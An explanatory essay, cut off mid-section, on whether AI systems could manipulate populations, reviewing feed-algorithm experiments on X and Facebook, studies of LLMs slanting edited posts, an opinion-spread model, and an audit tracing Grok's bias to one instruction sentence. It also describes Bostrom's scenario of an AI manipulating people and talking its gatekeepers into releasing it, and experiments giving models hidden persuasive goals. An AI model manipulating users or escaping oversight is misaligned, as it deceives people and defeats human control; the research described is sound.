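# Could an AI manipulate a population through the information it controls, and can one false story start a riot?

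## The question and the terms it needs

Information control is the power to decide what people see, in what order and in what words, or to supply the content itself. Editors, broadcasters and censors have always had some of this power, but over the past two decades a large share has passed to software. Programs on social media platforms choose which posts each user sees first, and since the early 2020s people have also asked chatbots, programs that reply in ordinary language, about politics, health and money. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review on which more than 100 experts advised, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

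Could an AI system manipulate a population through the information it controls, and can one false story start a riot? The second question is older and does not involve AI. It is a useful check on the first because riots give some idea of what information can do to a crowd when nobody has engineered it.

An AI system can control information in four ways. It can select which existing posts or articles reach a reader and which come first. It can draft, edit, summarise or explain the messages that people send one another, which researchers call AI-mediated communication. It can converse with one person at a time, answering and arguing. Or it can pose as many people by running a large number of accounts, so that an opinion looks more common than it is.

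The first route usually depends on a feed algorithm, the program that selects and orders the posts each user sees. In a typical design, the program collects candidate posts and uses the user's past behaviour to estimate how likely they are to like, answer or share each one. It multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds the results to get a score for each post, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Anyone who can change the weights can change what millions of people read without writing or deleting any posts.

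The other three routes now depend mostly on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that chatbots run on. Engineers train an LLM on text, first to predict the next fragment of a passage and then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The company that operates a chatbot can normally place standing instructions before every conversation, and users do not usually see them. The company could use these to have the chatbot speak well of one candidate, or steer people away from a subject, without users noticing.

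### Five steps

"Manipulating a population" is too large a claim to test in one piece. It breaks into five smaller ones:

1. A system controls information that people actually take in.
2. That control changes what they believe.
3. The changed beliefs change what they do.
4. The effect reaches a whole population.
5. The effect survives exposure and correction, so that people go on believing or acting as before once they learn who was steering them or that the claim was untrue.

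Each step needs a different kind of evidence. For the first, it may be enough to have a log of what the system showed and some idea of where else its users get their news. The second needs an experiment that randomly assigns people to see different things and compares their opinions afterwards. The third needs a record of conduct, such as votes, donations or attendance at a protest, because a person can move ten points on an opinion scale and then do nothing about it. The fourth is the hardest to test, because an experiment reaches a sample of people for a short time, whereas in a real country those people talk to neighbours who saw something else, and rival groups run systems that push the other way. For the fifth, researchers have to tell people the truth and then go back to the same people later.

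Some invented figures show how the steps combine. Suppose a system reaches 30 million of a country's 50 million adults and changes the minds of one in twenty of them, and one in ten of those persuaded then acts on the new belief. That makes 1.5 million people persuaded and 150,000 who act. Those who act are 0.3% of the country's adults, which would matter only in a close election. But a hundredth of that number, 1,500 people, would make a serious riot if they all came out in one town on one night.

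Lasting control over what a country thinks requires all five steps, but a riot can happen when the fourth is barely satisfied and the fifth is not satisfied at all, because the damage is done before the correction arrives. Some people may also join in without believing the story that brought the others out.

### Rumours, false stories and conspiracy theories

People often use "rumour", "false story" and "conspiracy theory" interchangeably. A rumour is a claim that spreads before anyone has verified it, and it may turn out to be true. A false story is an untrue rumour or report, whether it began as an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the result of a powerful group's secret plan. Some conspiracy theories have proved true, so the label alone doesn't show that a claim is false.

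A rumour can turn out to be a false story and then develop into a conspiracy theory. Suppose messages begin to circulate in a town that the tap water is poisonous. The claim is a rumour until someone tests the water. If the tests come back clean, it was a false story. A resident who then decides that the council bribed the laboratory has adopted a conspiracy theory, and treats the clean result as further proof.

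### What counts as manipulation

An AI can change people's minds without manipulating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion broadly as any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour, and divides it by how it works. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and supplies facts, reasons and evidence that the other person can weigh. It succeeds only if the evidence stands up to that person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts.

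A woman selling a used car is using rational persuasion if she hands over the service record and suggests that the buyer bring a mechanic. Her attempt will fail if the mechanic finds rust. It is manipulation if she instead keeps the buyer waiting until closing time and presses him to sign when he is tired and wants to get home. She has told him nothing untrue, but she is counting on him not to think.

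Deception, on this account, is a type of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief, as the seller would if she wound back the odometer. Coercion and nudging are related to manipulation but distinct from it. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices, as when the seller refuses to give back the buyer's driving licence until he signs. Nudging changes how options are presented but leaves all of them open. For example, the seller might park the car she most wants to sell beside the entrance.

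People disagree about where manipulation begins, partly because they locate the harm in different places. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If a nurse tricks a patient into taking a medicine he needs, the outcome is good, but she has still bypassed his judgement, and on their view that counts against the act whatever the outcome. The European Union's AI Act emphasises outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues describe Article 5 as prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

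The Act's approach has some merit, since a ban on every appeal to bias would catch a good deal of ordinary advertising. But a developer testing a system before release can observe only the system's behaviour, not its outcomes in the world. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that a harm too slight to matter much to one person may add up to a large one across a society. This second point is important for a question about whole populations, and a test that looks for significant harm to particular people could miss such a harm.

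The word "deliberately" also makes the definition hard to apply. Suppose a company sets its feed algorithm to reward time spent on the platform, and the algorithm ends up favouring posts that make people angry. Nobody chose to bypass anyone's reasoning, so on a strict reading this is not manipulation, although readers may be thinking no more clearly than if somebody had planned it. Selecting which facts people see can also mislead them without telling them anything false. For example, someone might see ten accurate reports of plane crashes but never the number of flights that land safely.

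Measuring opinions in an experiment cannot fully settle whether people were manipulated. When participants change their minds after talking to a chatbot, good arguments may have moved them, or manipulative ones, or both. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy". A shift in opinion is evidence of influence, but whether it is also evidence of manipulation depends on what the system did to produce it and whether people were in a position to judge.

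### From the governing machine to superintelligence

The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In October 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December the French newspaper *Le Monde* ran a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar trained in logic, under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the governing machine"). *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010), a historical study of the review, counts it among the very first reactions to the book from outside the specialist world. At the time, almost no machine anywhere could be called a computer, and France had none.

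The full review, which the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), is more careful than its headline. Dubarle was considering collective processes that show some statistical regularity, and his two examples were economic phenomena and the movements of public opinion. (Wiener's English version keeps only opinion.) He asked whether a machine could gather data on such processes, combine them with the average psychology of human beings, and work out what was most likely to happen next. He compared government to a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, with many players and incomplete rules. A state that owned the machine would be the best-informed player in every game. Without violence, it could make everyone else choose between quick ruin and cooperation with its plan.

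Dubarle then gave a reason for doubt. People react to the game, and their reactions change its rules, sometimes very fast; the Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's election. He thought that only two conditions could make prediction and control stable. One was enough goodwill for people to hand their decisions to a few privileged leaders. The other was that most players remain sufficiently unaware of what was going on, while informed players exploited their ignorance and perhaps organised ways to maintain it. This second condition is close to the modern definition of manipulation. It also bears on the fifth step, because control that depends on people not noticing it is at risk once they notice. By September 1950, Triclot recounts, Dubarle was playing the idea down, writing in the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had scarcely begun to exist.

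Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) quotes the review at length and answers it. Wiener feared that governing machines, "though helpless by themselves", would let one person or group increase their control over everybody else. He added that political leaders might get the same result without machines, through techniques just as indifferent to human possibility. He did not fear that the governing machine would take control on its own, because it was "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, reads the passage as a warning about manipulation.

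Wiener added the reassurance that the machine could not yet account for the great range of probability in human affairs, and that it could dominate only a society in which individuals hardly differed from one another. This is a serious objection to any scheme that treats a population as one average person. It is weaker against a system that can converse separately with each user, although only experiments can show whether tailoring the message to the person makes much difference.

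In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the possibility that Wiener had set aside. He asked what an AI far more capable than any human could do if it sought control of the world, and listed six abilities that would matter: social manipulation, hacking, strategic planning, technological research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. He wrote that an AI could use social manipulation to recruit human supporters, to talk its gatekeepers into releasing it from isolation, and to persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action. Bostrom was analysing what would follow if a system had this ability. He offered no evidence that any system did, and in 2014 none came close.

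Wiener and Bostrom answered different versions of the question. Wiener's was about a person or an organisation using the machine to influence others, and Bostrom's was about the machine pursuing an aim of its own. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction, placing "influence and manipulation" among the risks from malicious use and "loss of control" among the risks from malfunctions.

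The two versions also need different evidence. Supporting the first requires showing only that the tool works and that somebody is willing to use it. The second is harder to support because it requires evidence that a system would adopt a goal nobody gave it and choose to influence people as a means of achieving it. Experiments on persuasion seldom test this. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, compared a model told to use manipulative tactics with one given only a hidden goal, but the researchers supplied the goal in both conditions. Testing what an AI system does unprompted requires separate experiments. Wiener's grounds for dismissing the second version have weakened, since they rested on the crudeness of the machines of his time, and today's AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision.

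Feed algorithms fit neither version neatly. A company sets the goal, usually to hold its users' attention, and if their politics shift as a result, the company may not have intended it.

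## A feed that chooses what people see: the X experiment of 2023

In the summer of 2023, users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" tab, which was the default, used an algorithm that reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow. This let researchers test the algorithm's effect on political opinion without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*.

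The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. They took a first survey in July, at the end of which the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds. The researchers paid them a few dollars to stay on that feed and take a second survey about seven weeks later, and 4,965 did so. Participants knew the general purpose of the study but not what the researchers expected to find. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, and 2,387 let the researchers list the accounts they followed.

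About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The main analysis counts everyone in their assigned group, including those who didn't keep to its feed, so it probably understates the effect on people who did.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Randomly assigning them to one of the two feeds therefore produced four groups, so the experiment could test separately the effects of turning the algorithm on for people who had it off and turning it off for people who had it on.

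### What changed when the algorithm came on

These are the averages from the second survey, with the size of each group in brackets. (Slightly fewer people answered the question about Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president.)

| | Stayed chronological (626) | Switched to algorithm (580) | Stayed on algorithm (1,918) | Switched to chronological (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
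| Call the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The first two columns show the effect of turning the algorithm on. People who switched gave 4.7 percentage points more weight to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 0.7 to 8.7. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to view Zelensky positively (1.8 to 13.0). All three intervals exclude zero, but they are wide enough that the effect on views of Zelensky, for example, could be barely noticeable or very large.

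Party identity and hostility between the parties did not change, and the estimated effect on a combined measure of the two was almost exactly zero. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from the University of St.Gallen, one of the researchers' own institutions, attributes this to opinions on current issues shifting more quickly than political identities, which may take far longer than a few weeks to change.

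Data from the browser extension showed that conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological one, while the liberal share was only slightly higher, at 33.0% compared with 32.0%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The algorithm changed who was posting much more. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

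Any of these changes could have moved people's opinions. Someone who came to view Zelensky less favourably may have read more attacks on him, or fewer news reports about the war. The experiment compared the whole algorithm with no algorithm, so it cannot separate these two explanations.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

The last two columns of the table show that people who gave up the algorithm held nearly the same opinions after seven weeks as people who kept it. The largest gap between the two groups was about one point. With more than 1,800 people in each group, this half of the experiment was also better able to detect a small difference than the other half.

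Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to the algorithm came across activists they had not been following, and some followed them. They became 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts (0.5 to 7.0), and those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 9.0 points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched (2.6 to 15.5). A chronological feed shows only accounts the user follows, so the algorithm could not have put those posts there directly. The 9.0-point estimate comes from a small subsample, since only 599 people across all four groups ran the extension at the end.

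By this explanation, turning off the algorithm changes little for long-time users because they still follow the accounts it helped them find. The table is consistent with this. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithmic feed gave much the same answers as people who had been on it all along.

But the researchers infer that the effect lasts by comparing two different groups of people, not by switching the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The algorithmic feed was the default, so everyone already using the chronological feed had at some point chosen it. These users were slightly older than the others, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Many had probably tried the algorithmic feed and disliked it, in which case the experiment measured the effect of returning to it, not of seeing it for the first time.

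Gauthier and colleagues tested this objection by reweighting each set of participants to match the other on these characteristics, and the results held. They acknowledge that reweighting cannot correct for traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to avoid the algorithm and to react differently to it. The finding that the algorithm affected the 580 people who switched to it holds despite this selection, because chronological users were assigned at random to switch or stay. But the algorithm may not have had the same effect on the other three quarters of users when they first started using it.

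### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

The asymmetry matters because the best-known earlier evidence came only from switching algorithms off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). During the 2020 US election, they moved a random sample of consenting users on each platform to a chronological feed for three months.

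People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, according to the research team's own summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). On Facebook they saw 15.2% more political content, 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Two companion experiments, one removing reshared posts and the other reducing posts from like-minded sources, did not shift attitudes either.

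Many readers took this as good news about algorithms. The political scientist Kevin Munger hoped it would be "the nail in the coffin" of what he considered the wrong criticisms of them. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, were more careful. They said they did not know why attitudes had not changed, and suggested that three months might be too short or that the platforms had already been around too long.

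The X experiment makes their second suggestion more plausible. Giving up the algorithm produced the same null result on X as it had in Meta's experiment, even though turning the algorithm on did change opinions on X. So the 2020 result cannot establish that Facebook's algorithm never influenced anyone. The X experiment doesn't establish that it did, because Facebook is a different platform and nobody has tested turning the algorithm on there. That test would be hard to run now because nearly all users have already spent years with the algorithm.

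The newest paper from the Meta project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. Its experiment cut participants' exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% over several months, and found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs. But removing a source that someone has read for years is a weak test of how it has already affected them. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026), a critique published by the University of Technology Sydney, also notes that from early November 2020 Meta ran 63 emergency measures to reduce falsehoods in everybody's feeds. By one estimate, these cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. The experiment therefore compared feeds with very little untrustworthy content to feeds that already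 had less than usual.

### How firm the X result is

Two of the three headline effects have p-values just above 0.02. If the algorithm had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 45 experiments. This is respectable but not overwhelming evidence, especially since the researchers asked many questions, which makes it likelier that at least one result would look significant by luck. To address this, they combined every question on policy and current events into one index. The index result is the one to rely on, and it shows a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations, about an eighth of the typical spread between people, with a p-value of 0.004.

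Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of the effect, while Democrats hardly changed, although the sample is too small to be sure. Yet the share of conservative posts rose more in Democrats' feeds, from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content they saw, compared with a rise from 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else. One explanation is that the posts mainly persuaded people who already leaned towards their views.

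In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), outside experts praised the method but were cautious about the conclusion. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, called the research rigorous but warned against assuming that all social networks influence opinion in the same way. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán noted that X's algorithm changes constantly and that the results could be different today. X has also added features based on its chatbot, Grok. The philosopher Belén Laspra concluded that the experiment "does not demonstrate massive manipulation" but does suggest a gradual influence on particular attitudes.

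Laspra also cited a survey in which about 21% of American adults said they used X. If all of them shifted by five points, opinion across the country would shift by about one point. That estimate is generous, because the participants were active users and the effect on occasional users is probably smaller. But it leaves out any indirect influence through journalists and politicians, who use X heavily.

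The experiment does not show that anyone intended the shift. The algorithm favoured posts that attract a response, and those in its feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist and another of the four experts, thinks the political effect may be a by-product of this, since the most engaging political posts on X at the time happened to be conservative. Earlier research cited by Gauthier and colleagues gives his view some support. It found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company.

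Later events look more suspicious. Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, and his colleague Mark Andrejevic analysed engagement with prominent political accounts late in the 2024 election campaign. After Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, far more than for other accounts. Right-leaning accounts in general also gained visibility. A change to the algorithm may have caused this, but a gunman also tried to kill Trump on 13 July, which may have changed what people wanted to read. Engagement counts collected from outside the company cannot distinguish between these explanations.

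### Re-ranking posts on purpose

In another experiment on X, researchers deliberately changed what people saw, choosing in advance which posts to move. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered a user's "For you" feed before it appeared on the screen. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in revised form in November 2025. An LLM scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The system treated a post as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight.

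The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days of ordinary use, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group (0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

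Two degrees is a small shift, and both intervals come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of rising hostility between American parties, and Quattrociocchi, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain (2025), agreed that a shift of this size is meaningful. The comparison doesn't show how long the shift lasts, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. By then, the effects on anger and sadness found in short surveys inside the feed had already disappeared.

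Piccardi and colleagues moved only posts chosen for their hostility, whereas Gauthier and colleagues, in the X experiment of 2023, switched on an algorithm that changed many things at once. This may explain why hostility between parties did not change in the 2023 experiment. An algorithm aimed at a particular feeling can apparently shift it within a week, even when the same platform's ordinary algorithm does not. Piccardi and colleagues did this without X's cooperation and without creating new posts, since the ones they added came from other participants' feeds. They also found no significant change in how much people used X, so a company watching only its engagement figures might not notice such an intervention.

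### From opinions to votes

None of these experiments tracked whether anyone voted differently. Facebook ran the largest test of political behaviour much earlier, on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. It put a reminder to vote at the top of the feed of about 60 million adult users, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and the profile pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. About 611,000 others saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, so they could check who had voted without relying on self-reports.

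The message with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the message without them had no effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the reminder brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, a total of 0.14% of the voting-age population. The indirect figure is less certain because it comes from multiplying a very small effect per friendship by a very large number of friendships.

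Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) reported a smaller effect of 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44) in *Social influence and political mobilization*. The effect was distinguishable from chance only after they adjusted for whether people had voted before. They estimated 270,000 extra votes in total, again mostly through friends.

Both reminders went to people regardless of party. But a platform could help one side by showing the reminder only to users it expected to vote that way. It would not need to change anyone's opinion, and very few votes can decide an election. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

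## An AI that rewrites and explains other people's posts

The feed experiments changed which posts people saw, but not what the posts said. Platforms have also built AI tools that rewrite or explain posts. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a button that used an LLM to improve a user's draft, but it has since withdrawn the feature. X has an "Explain this post" button, which asks the chatbot Grok for background on another user's post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked whether small biases in such tools could shift the opinion of a whole network. They tested how LLMs edit posts, built a mathematical model of how the edits might spread, and audited X's button.

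### Edits that lean one way

The researchers took human writing on 13 contested topics from two existing collections. One contains short Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other contains single-sentence arguments about abortion and seven more topics, including gun control, the death penalty and nuclear energy. The researchers asked nine LLMs from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) to improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts. Every request included an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

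To check whether the meaning survived, the researchers used five programs to score the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each program converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. It then measures whether the text is closer to the average of human posts labelled "in favour" or the average of those labelled "against". The final score is an average of the five programs' scores, weighted towards the more accurate programs. This score fell on the same side as the human label for about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments.

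The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. For example, one feminist wrote that wanting a better world "makes me ugly". A Llama model changed this to "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

The main analysis excludes edits that reversed a post's stance, because a user would probably reject them. Even without them, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, shifted posts towards supporting five of the six Twitter topics and opposing the sixth, atheism. The other models mostly shifted posts in the same directions. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), describes the general pattern as favouring gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and opposing atheism and the death penalty.

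This table covers the excluded edits. It gives the percentage of texts that changed sides, for Gemma and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only one of the nine models not available for download.

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
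| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, but it still turned about one in five arguments against gun control into arguments for it. Some reversals seem to come from missed sarcasm. One Twitter user mocked alarm about melting ice and added the tag #climatechangehoax. A Ministral model treated the alarm as sincere and changed the tag to #ClimateAction.

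Gemma's edits favoured Trump as well as Clinton, so a left-wing bias doesn't explain all of these results. Another possible explanation is that a model asked to make a post "more engaging" makes it warmer, and a warmer post about a candidate or a cause reads as stronger support. This would also fit the result on atheism, since many of the posts labelled "against" are Bible verses or expressions of faith.

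The scores are also open to some doubt. A post in which someone nervously joked about becoming a vicar fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on the atheism scale after the AI rewrote it, although neither version mentions atheism. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their method by adding political views to Gemma's instructions. As the instructions became more conservative, Gemma's bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed, so the scores do respond to political content. But no human readers judged the edits, and nobody tested whether users would accept them.

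Asking a model for its opinion would not reliably reveal how it edits. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinions and the slant of the edits was only moderate (0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match). The models gave favourable answers about atheism when asked directly, yet tended to slant posts against it when editing.

### How a small bias could spread

To estimate the effect on a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model that the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person in it starts with an opinion and never entirely gives it up. In every round they form a new opinion by averaging their starting view with what they perceive their neighbours to think. The weight they put on their starting view is λ (lambda), their stubbornness. The new element is an AI that alters what they perceive:

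xᵢ(t+1) = λ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and Wᵢⱼ is the share of i's attention that goes to neighbour j. The function f is whatever the AI does to an opinion on its way from one person to another. Its simplest form is:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The number ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The number m is the weight the original opinion keeps, so the AI shifts opinions further toward ν when m is lower. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8, a post expressing an opinion of 0.4 reaches readers as 0.44, and one expressing 0.9 reaches them as 0.89.

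If we substitute the second formula into the first and set λ to 0.3, each person's next opinion is 30% their own starting view, 63% their neighbours' real opinions and 7% the AI's neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues liken the AI to an invisible neighbour. It is as if everyone in the network had the same extra acquaintance, whose opinion is always 0.8.

Suppose the population's average opinion starts at 0.4. A single pass through the AI would raise it by 0.04, which is the one-off bias. If everyone begins at exactly 0.4, the average is 0.428 after one round, 0.446 after two and 0.457 after three, and it eventually settles at about 0.476. It passes 0.44 because people who have already shifted write posts that start from a higher point, and the AI then raises those posts too. The third of the paper's propositions gives the final shift directly:

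shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias = 0.7 / 0.37 × 0.04 ≈ 1.89 × 0.04 ≈ 0.076

The proposition assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that every post passes through the AI, and that f has the simple form above. It also assumes that each person influences others as much, in total, as others influence them. This holds among friends who influence one another equally, but not on a platform where a few accounts have millions of followers.

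Even under these assumptions, the network amplifies the bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If people are twice as stubborn, with λ at 0.6, the multiplier falls to 0.625 and the final shift to 0.025, which is less than the one-off bias. The AI can pull the average towards its neutral point but never past it, so in this example repetition could never take the population above 0.8.

The shift lasts only while the AI keeps editing. Without the AI, the formula reduces to Friedkin and Johnsen's original, and the average drifts back to 0.4 because nobody's starting view has changed. The model therefore doesn't support the claim that the effect would survive exposure. Real starting views may change over time, though. In the X feed experiment, people kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them, which is one reason an effect might persist.

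Tsirtsis and colleagues then dropped several of the assumptions and ran simulations on real networks. The largest part of the work used a map of about 81,000 Twitter accounts and 1.8 million follower connections. They replaced the simple f with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits, let stubbornness vary between people, and applied the AI to only some users' posts. In the abortion simulation, 40% of users initially leaned in favour. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side, but it moved towards "in favour" as more users adopted the tool.

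When 60% of users adopted the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, depending on how stubborn and how divided the population was. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. Even a ratio this large can mean a small shift. If the one-off bias were 0.005, for instance, the average would move by less than 0.05.

Only the connections in these networks were real. The researchers drew the users' opinions and stubbornness at random, whereas in real life people with similar views tend to cluster. They also chose a language model that reverses posts more readily than GPT-5.6 Luna, and left out news events and competing AI tools. But the study may miss part of the effect, because it assumes that using the tool does not directly change the writer's own opinion, and earlier experiments it cites suggest that writing with an opinionated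 LLM can change it.

The connections also stay fixed, although an AI that changes how people talk may change whom they talk to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) argues that this could bring people with different opinions into contact. Nobody has measured either effect on a live platform, though Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study of how AI bias spreads.

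### One sentence in Grok's instructions

The audit examined "Explain this post", a feature that people already use on X. X has published the instructions it gives Grok for this feature, so the researchers could recreate it through the developer's own interface. They chose 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They ran each post five times, and Grok gave three short claims each time, for a total of 1,170. Another LLM, GPT-5.4, classified every claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

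When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported its position and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated answers to the same post, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95% interval 9 to 38) and contradicted pro-choice posts about 4 points more often than pro-life ones (1 to 8).

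X's instructions include four guidelines on what makes a good answer. The researchers removed them one at a time and ran the posts again. Three of the removals did not significantly reduce either bias. The fourth removed a sentence that asks for "truthful and based insights" and for "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang praising someone who speaks their mind regardless of what others think.) Without this sentence, the support bias fell by about 20 points, and neither bias was distinguishable from zero.

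This is stronger evidence than the overall figure of 24 points. Pro-life and pro-choice posts may differ in ways that affect how an honest explainer would answer them. If more of the pro-life posts made factual claims, for example, Grok would have had more to confirm. But the posts were the same with and without the sentence, so differences between the two groups cannot explain why the bias disappeared. The test doesn't show which words were responsible, since the researchers removed the whole sentence.

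The posts date from 2016 and concern a single topic, so the same sentence might push in another direction, or not at all, on immigration or vaccines. An AI also judged the claims, using 15 labelled examples. Some of those examples are factual statements. One that compares the risk of dying from an abortion with the risk of dying in childbirth is labelled "for". The audit therefore measured which side Grok's claims helped, not whether they were true.

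The audit also didn't measure how many people press the button or whether the answers change their minds, and it doesn't show that anyone at X set out to favour the pro-life side. But it does show how easily a platform could introduce such a bias on purpose. The editing models had leaned in favour of abortion, while Grok leaned against it because of one sentence in its instructions, which an employee could rewrite in a minute. X chose to publish those instructions. Without them, outsiders could still have found the bias, but they would have struggled to trace its source.

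### What European law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that slanting people's posts in this way is "problematic" but legal in the European Union. They consider the AI Act, which mainly regulates AI systems and the companies that develop or use them, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

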